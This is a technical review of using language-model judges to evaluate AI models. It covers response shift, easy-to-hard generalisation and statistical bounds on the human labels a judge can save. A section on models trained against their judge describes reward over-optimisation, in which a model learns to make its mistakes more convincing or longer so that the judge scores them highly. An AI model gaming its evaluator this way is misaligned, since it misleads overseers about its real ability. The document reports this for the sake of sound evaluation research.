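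The same pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro. Singh and colleagues trained Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on 10,000 pairs of each type, again with three recipes. The judges trained on weak responses lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones, and training on strong responses gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. All six judges trained on strong responses did slightly worse on weak ones. By the first calculation, the mismatch lowered scores by about one point, and there was no difference in difficulty. They attribute the smaller effects to the questions, which depend more on knowledge than on long reasoning. Perhaps a false statement of fact looks much the same whichever model makes it, while worked solutions differ more from one generation of models to the next.

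Some of the judges were hardly weaker than the models they judged. Mistral-24B solved 42% of the mathematics problems, and the three strong models in its test set solved 42% to 50%. The two smaller base models solved only 23% and 26%, yet their scores fell by about as much as Mistral-24B's on average when they judged strong responses (4.3 and 3.0 points, compared with 3.4). Their weakness appeared instead in their overall accuracy, which was about 60% with the combined recipe and strong training data, compared with 71% for Mistral-24B. The experiment therefore measures the effect of unfamiliar responses fairly well, but provides much less evidence about judges far weaker than the models they judge.

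Like Chen and colleagues' comparison of answers to the same question, it leaves out mistakes a model makes every time, because each pair needs a right and a wrong answer from the same model. Llama-3.3-70B produced both on only 47% of the mathematics problems and 34% of the MMLU-Pro questions.

### New questions

To test the other kind of change, Singh and colleagues compared accuracy on new questions with accuracy on questions from the training set. The responses were new in both cases and came from the same type of model as in training:

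QuestionGen = accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on seen questions.

On mathematics, 17 of the 18 judges did worse on unseen questions than on seen ones. The drop was at most 6.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter judges, but reached 10.2 points for Mistral-24B with the combined recipe and strong training data. Accuracy also fell for all 12 MMLU-Pro judges, by 1.2 to 4.5 points. The unseen mathematics questions weren't much harder, since the untrained models' accuracy on the two sets was within two points.

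A likely explanation is that the judges had partly memorised the answers. A judge repeatedly trained to prefer a response ending in 10 over one ending in 4 may later recognise 10 as the correct answer to that problem, even in a response it has never seen. Cobbe and colleagues suspected the same of their verifier when it was trained on few problems. A larger model can memorise more, which would also explain why Mistral-24B lost the most.

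Singh and colleagues point out that a developer can improve a judge by training it on the questions it will later evaluate. But this requires knowing which responses are correct, and a developer who has the answers can usually give them to the judge as references instead of training it to remember them. Testing a strong model's newest abilities will also often require new questions, where memorised answers don't help.

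### Retraining an old judge

A developer can continue training an old judge on newer responses instead of training a new judge for each generation of models. Singh and colleagues tried this with their DPO judges for mathematics. They had already trained each judge on the weak training pairs for three passes, and then trained it on the strong pairs for one. This last pass took about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge.

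| Base model | Old judge | Old judge after retraining | New judge trained on strong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The accuracies are for strong responses to unseen questions. Retraining helped Llama-3.1-8B but barely helped the other two, and all three remained about four points behind the new judge. Singh and colleagues conclude that the advantage of starting from scratch "largely disappears", but the values they cite, 0.0 points for Ministral-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, match the differences between the retrained judges and the old ones, so they show how little retraining helped.

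Retraining narrowed the gap between each judge's accuracy on weak and strong responses, but for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B this was mainly because accuracy on weak responses fell, by 1.1 and 1.7 points respectively. Both gained about three points on strong responses to questions from the training set, so retraining may mainly have made them memorise those questions. A longer run or a different recipe might have worked better. A second setting, which allowed larger changes to the judge, helped Llama-3.1-8B a little more but made the other two worse than before retraining.

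A new judge can usually replace the old one without much loss of accuracy on older models. On mathematics, the judges trained on strong responses were on average 1.1 points less accurate on weak responses than those trained on weak ones. On MMLU-Pro, they were between 0.2 points less accurate and 1.4 points more accurate. Two judges with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes, so a developer comparing an old model with a new one should score both with the same judge.

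Both kinds of update require correct verdicts on the newest model's responses, but the hardest tasks may not have an answer key. Singh and colleagues had to drop every pair on which GPT-4o, the teacher, never reached the right verdict. If the tested model were stronger, they would probably have to drop more of the important pairs.

### Learning from easier problems

If correct verdicts are available only for easier problems, a developer can train the judge on those and hope that it generalizes to harder ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that built S2J) tested this on MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. The team treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and trained evaluators only on solutions to the easy problems. Some evaluators learned to predict whether the final answer was right, some whether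 each step was right, and some both.

A generator, also trained only on easy problems, wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the evaluator's usefulness was measured by comparing two ways of choosing an answer from them. Majority voting submits the most common final answer. Weighted voting adds up the evaluator's scores for all the solutions that reach each answer and submits the answer with the highest total. Weighted voting did better than majority voting, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems. An evaluator with 7 billion parameters improved the results of a generator with 34 billion, although a 34-billion-parameter evaluator gave clearer improvements.

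Similar evaluators also helped with programming. An evaluator trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on harder, interview-level problems was 25.8%, compared with 19.4% when the model wrote a single program by always choosing the most probable next token. On competition problems, accuracy rose only from 8.5% to 10.0%.

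The gains were smaller when Sun and colleagues used the evaluator's scores as a training reward for a 7-billion-parameter model. The best run with human-labelled steps raised the share of easy problems solved from 28.2% to 45.4%. The share of hard problems solved rose only from 12.2% to 14.9%, or about seven more problems in the test set. In another experiment, the model solved 16.0% of the hard problems after training only on easy ones, but 10.7% when training also included hard problems that only the evaluator could score. A different training algorithm avoided this drop.

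These results seem to conflict with the shelf-life study because the two use different standards of success. Sun and colleagues asked whether using an evaluator works better than using none. Singh and colleagues asked whether a judge does as well on strong responses as on weak ones, or as well as a judge trained on strong responses. A judge can score several points lower on unfamiliar responses and still be very useful. The judges trained on weak responses scored an average of 50.9% on strong ones, compared with 31.6% for the untrained models.

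Another measure from research on easy training data makes the comparison more direct. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports how much of the gain from training on hard data a model gets from easy data alone:

share recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) ÷ (trained on hard − untrained),

with each term an accuracy on hard questions. The share was 70% to 100% for models that answer questions themselves. Putting weak and strong responses in place of easy and hard data gives a corresponding figure for Singh and colleagues' mathematics judges: (50.9 − 31.6) ÷ (55.0 − 31.6), or about 83%. For eight of the nine judges, the share was between 76% and 98%, and for Llama-3.1-8B with DPO it was 47%. In both lines of research, then, most of the benefit of training carries over, but usually not all of it.

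The two studies also changed different things. Sun and colleagues made the problems harder, while Singh and colleagues kept the problems the same and changed the models that answered them. A new leading model often brings both changes, because its developer will want to test it on problems that earlier models couldn't solve, and the losses could then add up.

How much carries over probably depends on the size of the change. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six data sets from the results of thousands of models. Their formula gives the probability that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β:

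P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The researchers sorted each data set into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most on neighbouring groups and sometimes made a model worse on groups of very different difficulty.

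This experiment tested models that answer questions, and judges may behave differently. It also used supervised fine-tuning, which may generalise less well than other methods. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy tasks improved results on harder ones for every method compared except plain supervised fine-tuning. But the warning about large differences is still relevant to the shelf-life study, whose strong models solved only about twice as many mathematics problems as its weak ones. A judge that keeps 83% of its gain across that gap in ability might keep much less when the tested model is several generations ahead.

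Human labels such as the levels in MATH may also be a poor guide to the distance. Kordi and colleagues compared their estimates with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps, and mostly found little or no correlation. If a developer trains a judge on problems that people find easy, some of them may be hard for models, which would make the judge appear to generalise further than it does.

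### Models trained against their judge

Developers usually don't train new models to suit a particular judge. But if they use a judge's scores as a training reward, the model learns to produce whatever that judge scores highly, including outputs that don't deserve the score. This is called reward over-optimisation.

Selecting the best of many responses has a similar effect, as Cobbe and colleagues found when their verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from. Suppose one response in 1,000 is wrong but has a feature that makes the judge rate it above every correct response. The chance that a set of 16 responses includes at least one like this is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, but for a set of 1,000 it is 63%. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because each time a misleading response earns a high reward, training makes similar responses more likely.

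Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. Increasing the size of the trained reward models or the number of training labels reduced the problem. Sun and colleagues suspected over-optimisation in their own results too, because choosing the solution with the highest score did worse than weighted voting, which gives less influence to any one overrated solution.

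*VeriGate* (2026) compared incorrect mathematics solutions that an evaluator of individual steps scored highly with incorrect ones that it scored low. The highly rated solutions generally had more words and steps. Length may not have caused the high scores, since longer solutions may differ in other ways. But if it did, a model could easily learn to raise its scores by writing more.

Over-optimisation can raise the score a judge gives a model without improving the model. In the earlier example, the judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 40% of incorrect ones, so it gives a model that is right 80% of the time an accurate score of 80%. If the model learns to make its mistakes more convincing, so that the judge accepts 80% of them, the score rises to 88% although the model is still right only 80% of the time.

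A developer can reduce the risk by using one judge for training and another for evaluation, but only if the two have different weaknesses. However, the misleading responses in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* also did well on a benchmark not used in training. Retraining the judge can also help, but the new training pairs must include the model's latest misleading responses, correctly labelled. Someone therefore has to identify those responses without relying on the judge they were optimised to mislead.

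## How much human labelling a weaker judge can save

A developer who only needs a model's overall score can tolerate some wrong verdicts from a judge, provided there are a few correct labels to measure the judge's error. Suppose a new model answers 10,500 questions. Experts label 500 of the answers as correct or incorrect, and a judge gives a verdict on all of them. If the model is right 90% of the time, the experts' labels alone estimate its score to within about 2.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The judge's verdicts cover every answer, but they estimate how often the judge accepts an answer, not how often the model is right. Combining the two can reduce the number of labels the developer needs, though only modestly if the judge is weak.

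### A judge that ranks models backwards

Relying on the judge alone can rank models in exactly the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* for yes-or-no questions when the judge uses its own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, model A answers 85 correctly and model B answers 95 correctly, and both models are right wherever the judge is right. Every wrong answer from either model then matches the judge's answer, so the judge gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85.

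A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a model and a judge that are both wrong give the same answer. Model A matches the judge on the 80 questions they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B matches the judge on the same 80 questions but only 5 others, so it scores 85. Under these assumptions, a model's measured score drops with each additional question it answers correctly.

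Real models don't satisfy the assumptions exactly, but a weaker judge can still distort rankings considerably. Llama-3-70B answered 79% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When its answers were used as the answer key, the ranking of the ten leading models of mid-2024 changed a great deal, although it did not reverse.

A much less accurate judge can rank models well if its mistakes are random. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct answer to 60% of the MMLU questions and a random wrong answer to the rest, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. With four options, such a judge accepts 60% of correct responses and about 13% of incorrect ones, whichever model wrote them. So a better model still gets a higher score, though the gaps between models shrink by about half.

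In general, the judge's score differs from the true score by

bias = (1 − true negative rate) × (1 − b) − (1 − true positive rate) × b,

where b is the share of questions the tested model answers correctly. A high agreement rate limits this bias less than one might expect. If the judge agrees with ground truth on 85% of responses, its score can be up to 15 points too high for one model and 15 points too low for another. Without knowing more about the judge's mistakes, a developer could rely on the order of two models only if their true scores were more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and to separate two models 2 points apart, the judge would need an agreement rate above 99% on both.

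### Correcting the judge's score with a few labels

The expert labels make it possible to estimate the bias and remove it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI), and *AutoEval Done Right* applied it to the evaluation of models. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Calculate the share of unlabelled responses that the judge accepts.
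2. On the labelled responses, subtract the share the judge accepts from the share that are correct.
3. Add the difference to the first figure.

Suppose the tested model is right 90% of the time and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.88 and a true negative rate of 0.58. The judge accepts 88% of the correct responses and 42% of the incorrect ones, or 83.4% overall. Among the 500 labelled responses, we would expect 450 to be correct and the judge to accept 417, a difference of 33 responses, or 6.6 percentage points. Adding 6.6 points to the judge's 83.4% gives the true score of 90%.

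The corrected score is right on average, but any one estimate may be far off, because it depends on which 500 responses the experts happened to label. In this example, its variance is about 70% higher than that of the plain average of the expert labels, so the developer would have done better to use that average and ignore the judge.

A weight λ solves this problem by controlling how much the judge counts:

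estimate = share of labelled responses that are correct + λ × (share of unlabelled responses accepted − share of labelled responses accepted).

With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the judge, and with λ = 1, it is the same as in the three steps. The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample is unusual. If a larger share of its responses are correct than in the rest, the judge will probably accept a larger share too, which makes the term negative and lowers the estimate. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

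To find the best λ, let s be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let v be 1 if the judge accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. With n labelled responses and a very large number of unlabelled ones,

variance of the estimate = (1/n) × [Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, v) + λ² Var(v)].

This is smallest when λ = Cov(s, v) ÷ Var(v), which gives

variance of the estimate = (1/n) × Var(s) × (1 − r²),

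where r is the correlation between verdict and truth. Using the labels alone gives a variance of Var(s)/n. The sample efficiency factor is the second variance divided by the first, and it says how many times more labels the developer would need to reach the same precision without the judge:

sample efficiency factor = 1 / (1 − r²).

With only N unlabelled responses, r² × N/(N + n) replaces r², so the factor is somewhat smaller. It approaches 1/(1 − r²) as the number of verdicts grows, but never exceeds it. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method can do better using only the judge's verdicts and a random sample of labels, without taking the content of the questions into account.

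### Why the factor stays below two

The main theorem in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* applies when the judge's agreement rate is at least one half and no higher than the tested model's score. The sample efficiency factor is then at most 2, so the developer still needs at least half as many labels as they would without the judge, however many verdicts it gives.

The condition compares two models, but it can also be stated in terms of the judge's rejections. A judge that accepted every response would have an agreement rate equal to the model's score. A judge exceeds that rate only if it rejects more incorrect responses than correct ones. The theorem therefore covers every judge whose rejections are wrong at least half the time, as long as its overall agreement rate is at least one half.

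The proof rests on how much uncertainty a verdict leaves. Let x be the share of responses with a given verdict that are correct. The truth still varies among those responses, with variance x(1 − x). The unexplained share of the variance is therefore

1 − r² = average of x(1 − x) ÷ [b(1 − b)].

Dorner and colleagues show that, under the theorem's condition, the average of x(1 − x) is at least (1 − b)/2, so 1 − r² is at least 1/(2b) and the factor is at most 2b. For a model that scores 90%, b is 0.9 and the limit is 1.8. A judge reaches this limit if it rejects every incorrect response and an equal number of correct ones.

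A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the tested model can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 2. If it makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε between 0 and 1, the factor is at most 2/ε. A 90% reduction is a factor of 10, so it requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. If the model scores 90%, at most 2% of the judge's verdicts can be wrong, and if it scores 98%, at most 0.4%.

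### Two judges for the same model

The theorem covers the judge in the earlier example. Suppose fine-tuning raised its true positive rate to 0.97 and its true negative rate to 0.80. The table compares the judge before and after fine-tuning on a model that scores 90%, assuming a very large number of unlabelled responses.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.88 | 0.97 |
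| True negative rate | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 95.3% |
| Share of rejections that are right | 35% | 75% |
| r² | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Sample efficiency factor | 1.16 | 2.26 |
| Labels needed to match 500 without a judge | 431 | 221 |

The limit does not apply to the fine-tuned judge because only 4.7% of its verdicts are wrong, while the tested model gets 10% of the questions wrong. Both improvements are needed, since raising only the true negative rate would give a factor of 1.37 and raising only the true positive rate would give 1.54. False rejections do more harm here because nine in ten responses are correct, so even a low false rejection rate produces many of them.

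These rates are hypothetical, and a jump from 85% to 95.3% is larger than most of the fine-tuning gains described earlier. The advantage also shrinks as the tested model improves. If the next version of the model scores 97% and the judge's two rates stay the same, the judge's agreement with ground truth rises to 96.5%. But the judge now makes more mistakes than the model, so the theorem applies again and the factor falls to 1.52.

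### Why high agreement is not enough

A judge can have a high agreement rate and no bias yet save no labels. Suppose the tested model is right 99% of the time, and the judge ignores the responses and accepts 99% of them at random. The judge gives the correct score and agrees with ground truth on 98% of responses. But its verdicts are unrelated to whether a response is correct, so r is 0 and the factor is 1. The developer can't use the correct score either, because checking that the judge is unbiased on this model takes as many labels as measuring the model's score directly.

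The judge that ranked models A and B in the wrong order is almost as unhelpful. It agrees with ground truth on 80% of responses, but its verdicts would save less than 1% of the labels for either model. Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor can't exceed 1.125 for yes-or-no questions if the judge answers more than half of them correctly and the tested model is right on every question the judge gets right.

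They suggest balanced agreement, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, as a better measure. Writing B for balanced agreement, they show that

4b(1 − b)(2B − 1)² ≤ r² ≤ |2B − 1|.

A judge that accepts responses at random has a balanced agreement of 0.5, so both limits are zero. In experiments, the measured factors were much closer to the lower limit. That limit contains b(1 − b), which becomes small when the tested model is nearly always right, so even a judge with good balanced agreement may then save few labels.

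### What judges saved on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible factor for real models from the correlation between verdicts and ground truth. On MMLU, the judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, and each used its own answers as the answer key. The factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B, and was often much lower.

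On MT-Bench, GPT-4 chose between pairs of chatbot answers, and a majority vote of experts provided the ground truth. The factor by which GPT-4's judgments reduced the human labels needed came close to 2 for some of the six tested models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

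It helped somewhat to have the judge, Llama-3.1-405B, express uncertainty by reporting the probability it gave to the tested model's answer, instead of checking whether that answer matched its own. This raised the factor for every tested model. The factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5 points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI with such graded verdicts.

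When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude or Llama-3.1-405B, the factor did not exceed 2 in any of MMLU's 57 subjects, although a judge that is weaker overall could exceed that limit in any subjects where it is stronger. The factor exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4 and in one when Llama did.

None of these judges had been fine-tuned for judging. The MMLU judges didn't evaluate the tested model's reasoning, so they behaved exactly like the latent solver in Chen and colleagues' model. The experiments show that a strong general model used this way saves few labels, but they don't show how many a well-trained judge would save.

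More recent use of PPI has produced similar savings. In a case study from *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a judge's average score was off by about 13 points. Combining its verdicts with expert labels removed the bias and made 90% confidence intervals 16% to 20% narrower than with the labels alone. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so matching that precision with labels alone would take about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many.

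### What it takes to escape the limit

The theorem does not rule out larger savings from fine-tuning. Dorner and colleagues say these are possible on tasks where judging is much easier than solving, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. In both cases, the judge can make fewer mistakes than the tested model even if it is a worse solver.

Where judging is easier than solving, the judge has to use something other than its own answer. Suppose it accepts only responses that match its answer, and its mistakes are independent of the tested model's. On four-option questions, it would have to solve about 89% to escape the limit for a model that solves 90%. If the judge is a much weaker solver, fine-tuning it only to apply its own solutions more consistently therefore won't help enough. It needs checks that don't require a solution, or a reference to compare the response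 with, and training has to make it carry out those checks with very few errors.

Giving a judge reference answers doesn't guarantee that it escapes the limit. In *SLMJURY*, the best small judges were right on 92% to 97% of mathematics responses when they had the reference answers. That would be enough for judging a model that scores 90%, but not one that scores 98%. Writing references also takes expert time, but a developer can reuse them for every new model, while expert labels on one model's responses are of little use for evaluating the next.

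The other exception requires training data that still applies to the new model. If experts have to label thousands of the new model's responses to train the judge, those labels may already be enough to measure the model's score. The approach makes more sense when the labels are for earlier models' responses or come from answer keys. Singh and colleagues found that most of what a judge learns from weaker models' responses carries over to stronger ones, but losing even a few points of accuracy can matter. If a model gets 7% of questions wrong, the limit doesn't apply to a judge with a 5% error rate, but it does if response shift raises the judge's error rate to 8%.

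The cost of training labels also reduces the savings. In the example, the fine-tuned judge saved 279 of 500 labels. If experts had written 20,000 labels to train it, at the same cost per label, the developer would have to evaluate 72 models to recover the training cost. If the developer wanted more precise estimates, that number would fall, because each evaluation would need more labels and the judge would save more of them.

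The correction also needs labels that the judge wasn't trained on. A judge may have memorised the right verdicts for its training responses, so it would make fewer mistakes on them than on new ones. If it made none on 500 training responses, PPI would estimate its bias as zero. If the judge then accepted 83.4% of new responses from a model that is right 90% of the time, the model's score would stay at 83.4%.

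### Estimates that allow some bias

The theorem covers only unbiased estimates. A small bias can be worthwhile if it makes the estimate more stable, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this trade-off. Its method first restricts the judge's two error rates to plausible ranges. It then estimates them together with the tested model's failure rate, choosing the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable.

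The ranges are 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled responses, so the true rate should fall outside its range about a quarter of the time. Suppose 50 of 500 labelled responses are incorrect and the judge rejects 29 of those 50. The observed true negative rate is 58%, and the method would restrict the rate to between about 50% and 65%. More labels make the ranges narrower.

If a developer knew the judge's two rates exactly, there would be no limit of 2. Shen and colleagues show that the factor would then be

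1 + (number of unlabelled responses ÷ number of labelled responses) × r².

For the first judge in the table, with 10,000 unlabelled and 500 labelled responses, this is 3.75, compared with 1.15 when the developer has to estimate the rates from the labels. More verdicts would raise the 3.75 without limit, because when the rates are known, the judge's overall acceptance rate determines the model's score. If the judge accepts 88% of correct responses, 42% of incorrect ones and 83.4% overall, the model's score must be (83.4 − 42) ÷ (88 − 42) = 90%.

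*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares this to estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In both cases, the estimate is accurate only if the assumed error rates are. If the developer believes that the judge accepts 90% of correct responses when it really accepts 88%, the estimate falls from 90% to 86%, and collecting more verdicts won't correct it. An equally large mistake about incorrect responses matters much less, because they are rare. If the developer believes that the judge accepts 40% of them when it really accepts 42%, the estimate is 90.4%.

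Nobody knows the rates exactly, so the measured gains are smaller. Shen and colleagues tested their method on toxic comments and on unsafe chatbot responses. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI and similar methods. A version that also grouped the responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Since mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having up to about 10% and 43% more labels.

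In both main experiments, the judge was much larger than the model it judged. Llama-3.1-8B judged a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the comments, and Llama-3.3-70B judged the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca on safety. So the results don't show that a weak judge can save more than half the labels needed to evaluate a stronger model. With enough labels, the unbiased methods also become more accurate than any method that relies on fixed but slightly wrong error rates, because adding labels doesn't reduce the bias from those rates.

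Shen and colleagues suggest that future work could use error rates measured on another task with plenty of labels, which could provide new information. Using error rates from older models would be risky, though. Zhou and colleagues found that one judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematics solutions but only 17% of a strong model's. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions from either model and the strong model is right 90% of the time. A developer who used the weak model's 68% rejection rate would conclude that the strong model was right 99% of the time.

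### Choosing what to label and what to estimate

The theorem also assumes that experts label a random sample. Active testing instead uses a low-compute model to help choose which responses to label. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that this model can be smaller than the one being tested.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that when a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters guided the testing of one with 9 billion on a corrected version of MMLU, 144 chosen labels gave the same precision as 200 random ones, a saving of 28%. This is less than the theorem would allow a weak judge to save, but the small model's task is easier than judging because it only has to indicate where labels would be most informative. If it chooses badly, the developer loses precision but does not accept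 any wrong verdicts.

Developers often care less about a model's score than about whether a new version is better than the old one. If some coding tasks are hard to judge whichever version did them, the judge may make similar mistakes on both versions, and subtracting one score from the other then removes much of the error. But the versions' real results are also similar, so there is less of a difference to detect.

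*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) works out the balance between these effects. In a simplified case, the strength of the judge's signal relative to its noise changes by a factor of

(1 − correlation between the two versions' results) ÷ (1 − correlation between the judge's errors on them).

If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.6 and the judge's errors on them have a correlation of 0.8, the judge's signal is twice as strong for comparing the versions as for scoring one of them. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the signal is half as strong for the comparison. A judge that is systematically more lenient towards the new version also adds a bias that only more human labels can remove.

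A judge may not reduce the number of labels needed to guarantee that an update has made nothing worse. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tested PPI with a range of settings on 29 pairs of model versions, and no setting needed fewer labels than uniform labelling. Its own method, DISCERN, needed a median of 70 labels. The saving comes from labelling cases where the two versions disagree, since a label can't reveal a difference between two identical answers.

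A judge's comparisons can also predict a new model's ability without anyone labelling its responses. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a leading model from the previous half-year compares a new model's responses with those of older models whose abilities are known. Across 16 new models, these comparisons predicted ability better than having the judge score each response on its own, and the choice of judge among three strong older models made relatively little difference. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The prediction depends on new models winning comparisons for the same reasons as older ones did, and a new ability that the judge can't recognise would not raise a model's win rate.
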